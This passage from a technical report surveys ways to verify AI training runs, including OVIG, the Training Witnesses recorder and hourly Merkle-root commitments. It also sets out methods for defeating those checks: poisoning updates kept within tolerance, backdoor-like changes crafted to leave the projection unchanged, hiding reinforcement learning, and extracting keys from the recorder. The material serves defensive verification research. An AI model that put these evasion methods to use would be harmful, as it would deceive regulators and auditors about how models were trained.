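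Srivastava and colleagues tested this method on an image classifier with 23 million parameters and on GPT-2, a language model with 117 million, which they fine-tuned on Shakespeare. For both models, three types of GPU produced identical weights. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual for the company and 1.3 to 1.7 times as long for the auditor. The rounding logs for GPT-2 took up about 20 MB per step, so a million steps would require about 20 TB. The method has not been adapted to training that is spread over many GPUs.

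The client can use several auditors, and only one of them has to be honest. But every auditor needs access to the weights and the data, and must be able to afford the whole run. For the largest models, only a rival developer or a government could afford that.

The search through two trees is useful even without a full repetition. *TAO* (2025) uses it to narrow a dispute to a single mathematical operation in a neural network. It also sets an acceptable error for each type of operation, so the two sides don't need identical results and the developer can keep its normal, fast software.

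### What OVIG adds

Like SciCheck, *OVIG* checks a small sample, but it requires each segment to start from the checkpoint where the previous one ended. The company saves a checkpoint every few steps and, after training, posts one root that covers all of them in order. The first checkpoint must match the published starting model and the last must match the delivered model, so the company can't submit segments from a different run.

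A committee then re-runs randomly selected segments. For each one, it computes the gradient on the same data at its own end weights and at the company's, then compares the two gradients. *OVIG* uses gradients because clipping and scaling can shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. The committee also checks how the differences are spread across the gradient, since a single overall distance can hide a large change in a few places.

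To set the tolerance, the researchers ran a short stretch of honest training on ten types of GPU and allowed three times the differences they saw. Even without that safety factor, the test wrongly rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. The worst result in their tests of reusing a tolerance came when they applied one calibrated on one data set to another, which wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments.

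*OVIG* then simulated a company that nudges the model toward chosen wrong answers while staying just within the tolerance. The simulation used cases where the model had been nearly undecided, which are the easiest to change. Under a check on the distance between weights, similar to Proof-of-Learning's, the attack on the language model Qwen3-4B never worked when the verifier re-ran one step at a time. It worked 13% of the time with segments of 100 steps and every time with segments of 2,000. On an image classifier it worked 60% of the time even with single steps. Under *OVIG*'s own check it failed at every segment length. The comparison somewhat favours *OVIG*, because the paper used its own version of the rival check and did not reproduce the full Proof-of-Learning system.

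Long segments keep the overhead low. The researchers estimated it for a million steps of fine-tuning on one part of Qwen3-4B, with about 25 million trainable parameters. With 2,000-step segments and a committee of five re-running 5% of them, *OVIG* would add 14.3% to the computation. The company would store about 46 gigabytes of checkpoints and related records, compared with about 91 terabytes if it saved every step. By the researchers' estimate, the rounding logs of Srivastava and colleagues would take over 1,100 times as much storage as *OVIG*.

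*OVIG* has a serious weakness for a regulator because the company posts the root of its checkpoints only after training, and can rewrite the whole run until then. The fix is to post a root every epoch, as in SciCheck, while keeping *OVIG*'s rule that the segments must join up.

The committee also checks few segments, 25 out of 500 in the example above. This would catch a run with 10% of its segments false about 93% of the time, but a single false segment only 5% of the time. *OVIG* compensates by requiring a deposit that the company loses if it fails the check. A deposit of about $490 was enough for the fine-tuning job, but the deposit has to grow with what the company stands to gain from cheating. With a 5% chance of detection, *OVIG*'s formula sets it at roughly 21 times that gain, which would be a very large sum for a developer hiding how it trained a flagship product.

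*OVIG* also needs a majority of the committee to be honest, and the committee sees the data. The paper does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored state, and it warns that a tolerance may not carry over to a very different model or type of hardware.

### Re-running reinforcement learning

All the experiments described here used fixed data sets, but the method may still be enough to check a developer's claim to have done no reinforcement learning. The verifier would re-run each selected segment as ordinary next-word prediction on the committed text, and a segment that had used a reward would end at different weights. The verifier should also read some of the text, because a developer could let the model attempt tasks, keep only the successful transcripts and train on them by next-word prediction, which has much the same effect as reinforcement learning.

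If a run openly includes reinforcement learning, the verifier could treat the committed transcripts as data and re-run only the weight updates. To confirm that the model wrote the transcripts, the verifier would also have to regenerate them exactly, using the committed random seeds that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose.

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes software that gave identical output in 1,000 repeated runs of a model with 8 billion parameters, but reduced throughput by about 62%. A second team cut the loss to about 34% and, with another project, made an entire reinforcement learning process repeatable. The paper concludes that exactly repeating runs of large models is an engineering problem that developers can solve, and that the remaining question is which parts of the process must be repeatable under a given rule.

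## Committing every training step: the Training Witnesses system

SciCheck and *OVIG* commit saved checkpoints, which are several, and sometimes thousands, of training steps apart. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a system that commits every step. They built it for academic research, where reviewers receive too many papers to check by repeating the training. A researcher uses it to show that a model came from the declared data and training procedure, and can post the result on a public leaderboard. A regulator could ask a developer for the same evidence.

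### What goes into each record

Each training step, or update, turns the current weights, the optimizer state and a batch of data into new weights and a new optimizer state. A recording program runs beside the training code and does the following at every update:

1. It fingerprints the weights, the optimizer state and the batch before the update.
2. It fingerprints the new weights and the new optimizer state afterwards.
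3. It hashes these fingerprints together with the previous record and a number unique to the run. The result serves as a random draw, which selects about 1% of updates for replay.
4. If the draw selects the update, the program repeats it with the declared training procedure and compares the results. It also writes one randomly chosen weight from each version into the record.
5. It adds the hash of the previous record, signs everything and switches to a new signing key.

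As in SciCheck, the commitment comes before the draw. The draw also depends on a secret inside the recording program, so the developer can't predict it. Anyone who reads the chain later can check that the fingerprints taken after each update match those taken before the next one.

The declared procedure is the compiled code that Jax and PyTorch, two widely used AI programming libraries, can export for a GPU. This code can use only its declared inputs, and the recording program measures the code's size so that the developer can't hide a data set inside it. The chain contains only a hash of the code, but the developer could show a regulator the code behind that hash. The code would show whether the updates used a reward, and a developer who declared one procedure and ran another would fail the replays.

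The program computes an ordinary hash of each whole batch and a rolling hash of every run of a fixed number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads). For example, if a text consists of tokens 3, 1, 4 and 1, its runs of three tokens, read as decimal numbers, are 314 and 141. The program gets the second number from the first by dropping the leading 3, shifting the remaining digits left and adding the new 1. This takes the same small amount of computation however long the run is. The real system does this with much larger numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a large prime.

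Anyone who has a passage of text can compute its rolling hashes and search the chain for them to find out whether the developer declared the passage as training data. The leaderboard compares the hashes on the chain with a collection of known texts and displays the share that match. A regulator would have reason to ask about a long stretch of unmatched text, because it could be private documents or transcripts that the model wrote during reinforcement learning. Because the hashes are unsalted, the developer's competitors can run the same search.

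### Why a projection costs less than a hash

A model with 2.02 billion weights takes up about 8 GB at four bytes per weight, and hashing all of it at every step would be slow. Instead, the GPU multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed matrix of random directions. This operation, called a projection, shortens every row of weights, and the program hashes only the shortened rows.

If a row has 2,048 weights and the projection shortens it to 21 numbers, about 1% of its length, the GPU does 21 multiplications per weight. Training uses most weights at least once for every token in the batch, often many thousands of times per step, so the projection adds little work. It is also a matrix multiplication, the operation GPUs do best.

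Most changes to a model's weights alter the projection because they are unlikely to cancel out in every direction at once. For example, projecting a row of four weights, 0.40, −0.10, 0.30 and 0.20, onto a single direction with 0.5 in every position gives 0.40. If somebody raises the third weight to 0.32, the projection becomes 0.41. To hide the change, they would have to lower the other weights by a total of 0.02. With one direction, a hidden change therefore has to alter at least two weights. Liu and Sharma prove that with $l$ random directions it has to alter at least $l+1$ weights in the row, which means 22 in the example with 2,048 weights.

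A projection also tolerates the small differences between types of hardware, which would completely change a hash of the whole model. In their experiments, Liu and Sharma treat projections as equal if they agree to about one part in 100,000. But their written protocol hashes the projection and requires an exact match, which removes this tolerance. A regulator checking a model on different hardware would need the projections themselves.

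The optimizer state gets a different fingerprint. The GPU combines all the state's values using random whole numbers that the recording program keeps secret and then discards, so nobody can recompute the fingerprint later. Two different states give the same result in one round at most half the time, so after 20 rounds the chance that every result matches is below one in a million. The fingerprint is used only to show that each update started from the optimizer state that the previous update produced.

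### Replaying one update in a hundred

Replay will expose a false update that changes the projection or the optimizer state, but only if the draw selects that update. With 1% of updates replayed, the chance of finding at least one of $k$ such updates is $1 - 0.99^k$.

| False updates in the run | Chance that replay finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 299 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

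The last row matches the hidden stage of reinforcement learning in the previous section, which lasts 1,000 steps in a run of a million. If a verifier re-ran 1% of that run in SciCheck's 50-step segments, it would find the hidden stage only 18% of the time. Both methods repeat 10,000 steps, but SciCheck's segments test only 200 separate places in the run, while single steps test 10,000.

This advantage disappears if the developer records the hidden stage as a single update. It could do 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning without logging them, then record the resulting weights as the outcome of one ordinary step. The draw would then have a 1% chance of selecting that step. The paper's proof covers this case, because its limit on the chance of escape depends on the number of false updates, not their size. The experiments did not test it, because they spread the false data evenly over the run.

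Such a jump would be much larger than a normal step, so a verifier could look for unusually large changes, as Jia and colleagues do with checkpoints. A large change in the weights would normally produce a large change in the projection, which is another reason to record the projections as well as their hashes. Liu and Sharma's system can also record the model's top predictions for each batch, and these might show a sudden change in behaviour.

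### Where the chain begins and ends

To link a chain to a released model, the verifier projects the released weights and searches the chain for the result. This would expose any training after the last record. The chain also contains a full hash of any checkpoint that the developer chose to release. The verifier needs the weights to check the link, so a developer that keeps them secret would have to let a regulator run the check on computers that both sides trust.

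The start of the chain is less secure. Liu and Sharma wanted to support fine-tuning, so a chain can begin from already-trained weights. A developer could therefore finish its reinforcement learning before starting the chain. The verifier receives the starting weights and has to check for itself that they look random, for example with the statistical test from Proof-of-Learning.

### Overhead in the experiments

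Liu and Sharma tested the recorder on models of 100 million to 2.02 billion parameters, with 1% of updates replayed. Training the largest model, which they split across two GPUs, took at most 1.19 times as long as usual and used at most 1.11 times the memory. In a short test on a smaller model, the training loss was identical with and without the recorder, so a developer could keep the record without ending up with a different model.

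Most of the extra time went to copying the optimizer state out of the GPU and waiting for the program to write the records. The program has to copy the state at every step because the draw that selects steps happens afterward, and about 99% of the copies are then discarded. The program doesn't keep a copy of the old weights, since it can recover them by subtracting the update from the new ones.

If cost rises in proportion to time, a 19% slowdown would add $19 million to a $100 million run. The system did best when it ran on more than one GPU, because it could copy data while the GPUs were exchanging results. That may help in larger runs, which spend a lot of time on such exchanges, but the measurements covered only two GPUs and 100 million tokens of training.

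### Detecting added, removed and substituted data

In the main test of detection, Liu and Sharma had the training code add undeclared sequences of text, leave out declared ones or swap declared ones for undeclared ones. When 1% of updates were replayed, the system detected all three almost every time once enough sequences were changed for meaningful poisoning, and the detection rates closely matched the theory.

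They compared these results with an earlier statistical test. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, developed the test because Shavit's inspection plan needed a way to recognize false records. It relies on the fact that a language model briefly overfits to the text it has just trained on. For a text $d$ and a checkpoint $W$, the score is

$$\mathcal{M}(d, W) = \text{average loss on unseen text} - \text{loss on } d.$$

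Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. The average score for each stretch of data was highest at the checkpoint right after the model trained on it. The pattern was clearer in larger models, up to about one billion parameters. A verifier can therefore check whether a checkpoint fits the data the developer declared for it without re-running any training. If the verifier samples 1% of the data, the statistical checks take about 1.3% as much computation as the training. The checks detected invented checkpoints that blended two real ones, and could distinguish honest training from training in which the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data.

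The test can't detect added data, because the verifier doesn't have the undeclared text and so can't compute its score. Liu and Sharma's comparison confirmed this weakness, but it used the statistical test alone, whereas Choi and colleagues also recommend re-running suspicious stretches. When they added undeclared computer code equal to 5% of one stretch, the score didn't reveal it, but the weights had moved unusually far and a re-run confirmed the cheating. They concede that even this combination would miss a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches.

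Choi and colleagues also derive the starting weights and the data order from a hash of the whole data set. Changing one document then changes both, so it is very hard to find a second data set that leads to the same final model. Like Shavit's advance commitment to the data, this defence doesn't extend to reinforcement learning.

### Trying to defeat the projection

A change that does not alter the projection could still go undetected in a replay. The replay compares one randomly chosen weight as well as the fingerprints, so it would probably detect a hidden change to nearly every weight, but it would almost certainly miss a change to 22 weights out of two billion. The proof therefore gives little protection against small hidden changes, and it matters whether they could do harm.

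Liu and Sharma tested this on a model with 100 million parameters. They trained it to behave differently on chosen texts and normally on everything else, using only changes that in theory leave the projection the same. The projection still differed for every modified model, and the models that had changed most on the chosen texts also behaved worse on ordinary ones. Rounding errors probably caused these differences in the projection, so an attacker who controlled the rounding better might avoid them. In a separate test, random changes to selected parts of a model either altered the projection or had almost no effect on the model's predictions.

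### The recorder runs on the developer's machines

Everything above depends on the recording program working as designed, and that program runs on the developer's own computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer controls the training script, data, memory and storage. They protect one component, a small program with scrambled code that holds the signing secrets and checks the rest of the system. They assume that the developer can't forge its behaviour, copy its code for use elsewhere or modify it without invalidating the chain. A developer who managed any of these could sign an entirely false chain, including replays that never took place.

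Hiding a secret key inside software that an attacker can read and run is called white-box cryptography, and its record is poor. *ECDSA White-Box Implementations* (Barbu, Beullens and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2021 contest in which programmers submitted programs that signed messages with a hidden key, and all of them were broken within two days. At the next contest in the series, the WhibOx contest (2024), the leading team extracted the keys from 46 submissions. Those attackers had the programs' source code, whereas Liu and Sharma distribute compiled code, which takes longer to understand. But a developer trying to hide how it trained a flagship model could spend months trying to extract the key.

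Liu and Sharma gave the software to an AI coding agent, Kimi K3, and asked it to produce a valid but false record. It failed after eight hours, but this is weak evidence of what a skilled team could do. Liu and Sharma did not commission a professional security audit. The recorder runs in the same Python program as the developer's code. It checks its own functions for tampering, but they describe this only as a best-effort defence.

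The paper offers a safer alternative, which would replace the scrambled program with a zero-knowledge proof that the recording code ran correctly. The overhead of 1.19 applies to the scrambled version. Shavit's plan avoids the problem by putting the recorder in the chip's firmware and having inspectors examine the chips for tampering.

### What leaves the developer during the run

In the standard setup, the software sends each record to the leaderboard's website as soon as it is ready. The website checks the records as they arrive, and signs and stores its result when the run ends. Liu and Sharma say they send the records live because the chain would take up a lot of space on the training machines. This also commits the developer to every step, with the website as recipient. With a small change to the software, a developer could instead save the chain on its own disk, and would not have to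 send anything outside the company until the run ends.

A developer that keeps the chain should at least send its latest hash to a regulator or a timestamping service every hour. The regulator would then rely much less on the scrambled program, which otherwise has to resist attack for as long as anybody might ask about the run. A developer that extracted the program's secrets in October, for example, still couldn't rewrite the hashes it sent in March. The system's changing keys offer some of this protection, because a thief who steals today's key can't work out yesterday's. But anyone who obtained the permanent key that authenticates each new run could build a whole false chain from the first step.

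The outside recipient would also see abandoned attempts. If the draw selected a false update, the developer could stop, discard the chain and start again. Liu and Sharma require the verifier to register each attempt and reject any run that the developer aborts. They add that a cheating developer would need about 100 full runs to get past the draw, but this is wrong for a developer with one false update, who would succeed on the first attempt 99 times out of 100. The register of attempts is therefore essential, and someone other than the developer has to keep it.

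Outside copies don't help if the developer tampered with the recorder before training started. The developer could then send out a false hash chain on schedule during the run, and every hash would match.

### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Llama 3.1 405B has about 200 times as many parameters as the largest model in the experiments, and developers train such models on thousands of GPUs. Liu and Sharma expect the recorder's time and memory use to keep growing predictably with model size, but nobody has tested it at that scale. The chain contains nearly one eight-byte rolling hash per token, so a run on ten trillion tokens would produce about 80 terabytes of hashes.

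The experiments used fixed data sets, but in principle the system can record any update that a GPU can run as a self-contained program. This includes a reinforcement learning update, with the transcripts and rewards as its batch. Replay would not show that the model had written the transcripts or that the rewards were correct, because it re-runs only the weight updates.

*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) covers part of that gap in a small reinforcement learning study with two simulated environments. The study's system puts every action and every optimizer update into a hash chain. A checker then repeats each recorded action from the same starting seed and requires exactly the same reward and next state. This confirms that the reward followed from the action, but not that the model chose the action, and the paper explicitly makes no claim that the logger was honest during training.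 Exact repetition would also be harder for an AI agent that uses live websites, because the sites change between the run and the check.

All the results for Training Witnesses come from Liu and Sharma themselves. No other group appears to have published a replication of the experiments or a security review of the recorder.

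## How often, in what detail and at what cost: a schedule for a large run

Nobody has tried the Training Witnesses recorder on a model with hundreds of billions of parameters, but a developer training one today could commit to its training record every hour with ordinary software. Suppose the model has 400 billion parameters, training lasts 90 days, and the developer sends a regulator one Merkle root at the end of each hour. The 2,160 roots, at 32 bytes each, total 69 kilobytes. The expense is in storing the records behind the roots, because the regulator may later ask the developer to open any of them.

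The other numbers come from *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), which describes training a model of this size on 2,048 Nvidia B300 GPUs. The run used 17 trillion tokens in batches of about 101 million and later 134 million, which works out to about 139,000 training steps. Spread over 90 days, that is about 64 steps an hour.

### The size of a checkpoint

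At two bytes per parameter, a common format for released models, the weights take up 0.8 terabytes (TB). A checkpoint from which training can resume is much larger, because it usually stores each weight at four bytes, plus two four-byte running averages that the optimizer Adam keeps for every weight. That makes 12 bytes per parameter, or 4.8 TB. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same ratio, with 840 gigabytes (GB) for 70 billion parameters.

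Measurements from real runs are close to this. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses 55 days in late 2025 when several South Korean companies trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, on 480 GPUs. Each checkpoint was 1,295 GB, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. At that ratio the example's checkpoints would take 5.1 TB. *FlashNext-RL* (2026), which describes a reinforcement learning run, reports 923 GB for a resumable checkpoint and about 225 GB for the weights alone. Trinity Large's checkpoints could be about a third smaller than they would be with Adam, because it used Muon for most of its weights, and Muon keeps one running average where Adam keeps two.

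The Solar Open team saved a checkpoint every 2.2 hours for most of the run, for a total of 523. The cluster's storage grew from about 450 TB to 963 TB, mainly because of checkpoints. Keeping all 523 would have taken about 677 TB, which is more than that increase, so the team probably deleted some.

In the example, keeping every hourly checkpoint would take 10.4 petabytes (10,400 TB). Keeping one a week, 13 in total, would take 62 TB.

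### How long hashing takes

A developer can hash a 4.8 TB checkpoint within an hour if it splits the work among several programs. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that hashing an 8.6 GB model on a CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, about a third of a gigabyte per second, a single program would need four hours for the checkpoint. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) estimates that hashing 10,000 models of 50 GB on a CPU would take 50 to 100 hours. At that speed, the checkpoint would take between half an hour and an hour.

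But each machine in a cluster already holds its own part of the checkpoint. If the example's 2,048 GPUs sit in 256 machines, each machine hashes about 19 GB, which takes less than a minute even at the slowest measured speed. The developer then combines the 256 hashes in a Merkle tree. The CPUs can do this from the saved copy while the GPUs keep training.

GPUs hash much faster than CPUs. Gan and Ghodsi's best method, which builds a Merkle tree directly in GPU memory, ran 11 to 269 times as fast as their CPU software and needed only 54 MB of extra memory for the 8.6 GB model. With SHA-256 on an A100 GPU, it ran up to 52 times as fast. They tested single GPUs and models of up to 1.6 billion parameters. A developer would need this speed only if it wanted to hash the weights much more often than once an hour.

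The length of the hash matters too. Amodo's *Network Traffic Hashing*, which compares hash functions for very large volumes of data, starts by working out how long the output must be to avoid accidental matches. Gan and Ghodsi's software divides a model into blocks of 8,192 bytes. The example's 2,160 checkpoints would contain about 1.3 trillion such blocks. If there are $n$ blocks and the hash has $b$ bits, the expected number of accidental matches is about

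$$\frac{n^2}{2^{\,b+1}}.$$

A 64-bit hash would produce about 43,000 accidental collisions, in which two different blocks have the same hash. With SHA-256, which produces 256-bit hashes, the expected number is less than 10⁻³⁶. The developer also has to commit the block size, because cutting the same checkpoint into blocks of a different size changes the Merkle root.

### What it costs to keep the records

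Suppose storage costs $20 per terabyte a month, roughly the list price of ordinary cloud storage, and a GPU costs $4 an hour. *HobbyLM* (2026) reports a similar GPU price, about $1,167 for 304 GPU-hours of training, or $3.84 an hour. At $4 an hour, the example's training would cost about $17.7 million.

| Records | Size | Storage cost per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2,160 roots | 69 KB | Almost nothing |
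| Metrics, at 1,000 numbers per step | 1.1 GB | $0.02 |
| Training text, at 4 bytes per token | 68 TB | $1,360 |
| 13 weekly checkpoints | 62 TB | $1,250 |
| Checkpoints before and after 29 randomly chosen hours | 278 TB | $5,570 |
| All 2,160 hourly checkpoints | 10.4 PB | $207,000 |

Storing every hourly checkpoint for ten years would cost $25 million, more than the training itself. Storing the weekly checkpoints and the training text for that long would cost about $310,000, or 1.8% of the training bill. Slower archive storage would cost less.

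Weekly checkpoints cost little to store, but to test any stretch of the run, a verifier would have to train from one checkpoint to the next, which would take up to a week and cost about $1.4 million. Testing a single hour costs about $8,200, but only if the developer has kept the checkpoints from the start and end of that hour.

The fifth row of the table applies the random draw that Nguyen and colleagues use, so the developer keeps only the checkpoints around the selected hours. If each hour has a 1 in 74 chance, the draw selects about 29 of the 2,160, roughly the number needed for a 95% chance of catching a run in which 10% of the hours are false. Re-running the selected hours would cost about $240,000, or 1.3% of the training bill. The weekly checkpoints are then a reserve for disputes about hours that were not selected.

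Compression can reduce the storage. *BitSnap* (2025) stores the weights in a sixteenth of the space and the optimizer state in half the space. *LayerCheck* (2026) saves only the layers that have changed meaningfully, which cut total storage by a factor of 17 on average compared with an earlier method. Both methods are unsuitable for verification if the restored checkpoint differs slightly from the original, because the developer would have to hash the compressed version, and a re-run would start from that version instead of the weights used in training. Storing identical parts only once is safer. The run in *FlashNext-RL* writes its frozen layers once and links every later checkpoint to that copy, and a Merkle tree can likewise reuse their hashes.

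### How often to send a root

A root fixes everything before it, so the developer can alter only what it has recorded since the last one. In the example, a weekly root leaves up to 10,800 steps open to change, a daily root 1,540 and an hourly root 64. Roots are small enough to send often, since one for every step would total 4.4 MB, but fingerprinting the weights at every step slowed Liu and Sharma's training by up to 19%. The developer can therefore commit metrics and data order every hour, or every minute, and add a checkpoint's hash whenever it saves one.

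Frequent roots also make a convincing false record harder to prepare. Suppose the developer spends an hour training the model to act autonomously and wants the record to show ordinary pretraining. It can invent the metrics in seconds, however often it sends roots. But if a verifier might re-run that hour, the developer also needs checkpoints that real pretraining would produce, and those take an hour to make on a cluster of the same size. With a single root at the end of the run, the developer could do this work later, whenever its GPUs were idle. Hourly roots would force it either to do both kinds of training at once, for an extra $8,200 per hidden hour, or to commit invented checkpoints and hope that nobody tests them.

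Developers have their own reason to save a checkpoint about every hour, because a crash destroys all the work since the last one. If a save takes time $\delta$ and crashes occur every $M$ hours on average, a standard formula for the best interval between saves is

$$T = \sqrt{2\,\delta\,M}.$$

Solar Open's cluster wrote its checkpoints at about 40 GB a second, so a 4.8 TB checkpoint would take two minutes to save. *BitSnap* gives 25 minutes for the slightly larger Llama 3.1 checkpoint, so the time depends heavily on the storage system. With two-minute saves and Solar Open's rate of one abnormal stop every 56 hours, the formula gives a best interval of 1.9 hours. According to Lablup, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on up to 16,384 GPUs, or about one every three hours. At that rate the best interval is 27 minutes. An hourly schedule lies between the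 two, so it would add few checkpoints to those the developer already needed for recovery.

### Fixed, random and event-driven timing

An hourly deadline is easy to enforce because the regulator's program can detect a missing root within minutes, but the developer also knows when each deadline falls.

A regulator could instead demand a root at random moments and allow only a few minutes for the reply. If the demands come every $T$ hours on average, an alteration that needs a window of $w$ hours escapes them with a probability of $e^{-w/T}$. The two methods have opposite strengths:

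| | One root every hour | A random demand every hour on average |
|---|---|---|
| Altering records from the last 10 minutes | Succeeds if no deadline falls in between | Succeeds 85% of the time |
| Altering records from the last 3 hours | Always fails | Succeeds 5% of the time |

If a random demand arrives while the network is down or a checkpoint is half written, the developer should be able to answer with the metrics so far and the hash of the last complete checkpoint.

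With event-driven timing, the developer sends a root when something changes, such as the data mix or the training code. This dates the change precisely. On its own it is a poor schedule, because the developer decides what counts as an event, and a regulator who receives no root for a week can't tell whether nothing changed or the developer hid a change.

The best schedule is probably an hourly root, extra roots for a short agreed list of events, and an occasional random demand. The list should include the start of a run, any change to the configuration, a restart from a checkpoint and the start of reinforcement learning.

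### What the timing reveals to rivals

If a developer sends a root to a public log every hour of the year, readers can't tell when a run starts and stops, but extra roots for restarts or checkpoints would still reveal information. Training stopped abnormally about every 56 hours on Solar Open's 480 GPUs and about every three hours on Llama 3's much larger cluster, so a rival that could see every restart could roughly guess the size of a cluster. A root for each checkpoint would also have revealed when each phase of Solar Open's training began, because the time between saves rose from 2.2 to 3.3 hours and then fell to 1.4 as the team trained on longer and longer texts.

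To avoid this, the developer can send the public log exactly one root an hour and include any restarts or configuration changes in it. Event roots can go privately to the regulator. The hourly root should go out at a fixed time, say ten minutes past the hour, because delays for hashing checkpoints would reveal when they are saved.

### Separate leaves for separate records

If the developer hashes a whole hour's record as a single file, a regulator who wants to see the loss function must also see everything else. A tree with eight main branches avoids this:

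| Branch | Contents | Size of a leaf |
|---|---|---|
| Header | Run name, attempt number, hour, previous root, number of leaves in each branch | The whole header |
| Configuration | Architecture, loss function, optimizer, learning rate | One setting |
| Software | Training code, libraries, GPU drivers | One component |
| Metrics | Loss, gradient size and other measurements | One step |
| Data order | A hash of the exact tokens in each batch | One batch |
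| Checkpoints | Weights, and separately the optimizer state | One named block of numbers |
| Events | Crashes, restarts, manual changes | One event |
| Reinforcement learning | Environments, reward code, attempts | One item |

To open one branch, the developer reveals its contents and three other hashes, which total 96 bytes. Each leaf needs its own salt, as in the four-row example, and the developer should use fresh salts every hour. If it reused them, the regulator could compare openings from two different hours and tell whether a branch it hasn't seen had changed.

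Chen and colleagues use a similar structure to answer questions about individuals' data. Their system puts five logs under one root, including records of which samples went into training and how much each one influenced a prediction. A person can then receive only the entries about their own data, with proof that nobody has altered them. The root stays the same size as the stored logs grow with every event. *Verifiable Training of AI Models* (Aguirre and Millet, 2024) describes a certificate, signed by a security chip, that ties together the training code, the data and the finished weights. The demonstration covers only fine-tuning and records the inputs and the result, but not the steps in between.

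Trinity Large shows why every hour's tree needs to include the configuration and software. During the run, its developers enlarged the batch, switched to a newer version of PyTorch and replaced the code that assembles batches. A verifier who had only the starting configuration would have re-run the later steps with the wrong settings.

The new batching program also makes data order harder to record, because it picks pieces at random from a pool of several thousand documents on each GPU. A list of documents therefore doesn't determine what the model read at a given step. Hashing the tokens of every batch commits the developer to what the model read, without having to reconstruct the pool.

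In the checkpoint branch, each leaf should hold a named block of weights rather than a file. The way a checkpoint splits into files can depend on the number of GPUs, so if the leaves were files, a developer that changed the size of its cluster could get a different root for the same model. The developer should also commit a hash of the weights in the format it will release, since training may use four bytes per weight and the released model may use two. With both hashes, a regulator can match the public model to the record without receiving the full checkpoint. Hashing layer by layer is slower than hashing the whole model, as Gan and Ghodsi found, but it shows which layers a later stage of training did not change.

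With small leaves, a developer could open 50 harmless rows and leave out the 51st. The header gives the number of leaves in each branch so the regulator can ask for all of them or pick some at random.

### The reinforcement learning branch

During pretraining, the eighth branch should contain an explicit statement that the run has no reward function and no environments. The developer can't later deny having made the statement, though committing to it doesn't prove that it's true.

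Once reinforcement learning starts, the branch holds four kinds of records:

- the list of environments, with a hash of each one's code and files
- the reward code, or the hash of the model that assigns the rewards
- every attempt the model makes, with the task, the full transcript, the random seed and the reward
- the hash of the weights that produced each group of attempts

The developer should commit the environments and the reward code before the first attempt, and again whenever they change. If it later describes a stage as training in politeness, the regulator can check this against the reward code. The list of environments may be enough to answer the question in the opening example. The developer should reveal the whole list at once, since it could otherwise reveal only the chat environments.

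The attempts take up little space. If the stage has 2,000 updates, each using 1,000 attempts of 50,000 tokens, the transcripts would come to 100 billion tokens, or about 400 GB, a twelfth of one checkpoint. Their hashes would take up 64 MB, and the developer could open any one of the two million attempts by supplying 21 other hashes.

If an environment uses live websites, the developer can record only the pages that the model received. A verifier could then confirm which text went into training, but not that the websites sent it.

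### Crashes and restarts

Long runs crash, and the record has to include the crashes. At Solar Open's rate, the example run would stop abnormally about 38 times in 90 days, and at Llama 3's rate about 700 times.

Suppose the developer saves a checkpoint at step 26,000 and sends the regulator a root covering steps up to 26,060. The run crashes at step 26,090 and restarts from the checkpoint, so the developer trains steps 26,001 to 26,090 again. The regulator's root now covers rows from the first attempt at steps 26,001 to 26,060, which is no longer part of the model's history. The developer must keep these rows. It should log the new ones as a second attempt and put the hash of the checkpoint at step 26,000 in the header, so anyone can see where the second attempt began.

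The repeated steps also provide a test that needs no extra training. If the developer restored everything correctly, the second set of losses should nearly match the first. *FlashNext-RL* found that resuming from a checkpoint reproduced the next step of the live run. A forger could copy the earlier losses and add a little noise, so agreement proves little, but a large mismatch needs an explanation. Solar Open lost an average of 0.98 hours of training to each of its 23 abnormal stops, or 1.7% of its total training time altogether.

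An honest restart can still break the sequence. *Daedalus-150M* (2026), a report on a small language model, describes a run that resumed after an interruption without the optimizer's running averages. The model then read some documents twice and skipped others, and the data set had shrunk slightly. A verifier re-running that stretch according to the original plan would get different weights. The event branch should record such changes when they happen, because an explanation first offered during an investigation is much less credible.

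Some faults damage the checkpoints. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026) describes machines that keep running but produce invalid numbers, which can spread into the weights and then into the saved copies. The team's software checks every machine for these numbers and stops the run when it finds any. A developer that notices the fault too late has to go back several checkpoints. The damaged checkpoints stay in the committed record, along with an event recording why the developer abandoned them.

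### Branches and abandoned runs

Developers also restart from checkpoints on purpose. HobbyLM's main phase stopped at step 81,062 of a planned 95,367, and its developer then continued from that checkpoint with the same optimizer state and different data. Another developer might start three such branches from one checkpoint and release the best. Each branch needs its own name and numbered series of roots, and the hash of the checkpoint it started from. The regulator can then trace the released model back through these hashes to its random starting weights and see which branches the developer dropped.

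A dropped branch should end with a closing record that gives the final step and the reason for stopping. Without one, the regulator could not tell an abandoned branch from one the developer had continued in secret.

Abandoned runs matter most when a rule limits total computation or forbids some kind of training. Aguirre and Millet point out that competition gives developers an incentive to under-report how much training a model needed and how many unplanned changes they made. Leaving out failures is also normal practice. HobbyLM's total of 304 GPU-hours excludes failed launches, smaller test models and later fine-tuning. Trinity Large's first runs were unstable, and before the final run its developers changed the method that spreads work among the parts of the model. To capture such attempts, the developer would register every run above an agreed size before its first step. A run that fails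 immediately would leave only a registration and a closing record.

### Late roots and missing checkpoints

The sender should run on a separate machine, so that a crash in the training run doesn't also stop it from sending roots. Solar Open's restarts took 33 minutes on average just to load the checkpoint and data, and some needed several tries, so an accurate record will have hours with no training steps. The developer still sends a root for those hours, covering the records of the crash and the attempts to restart.

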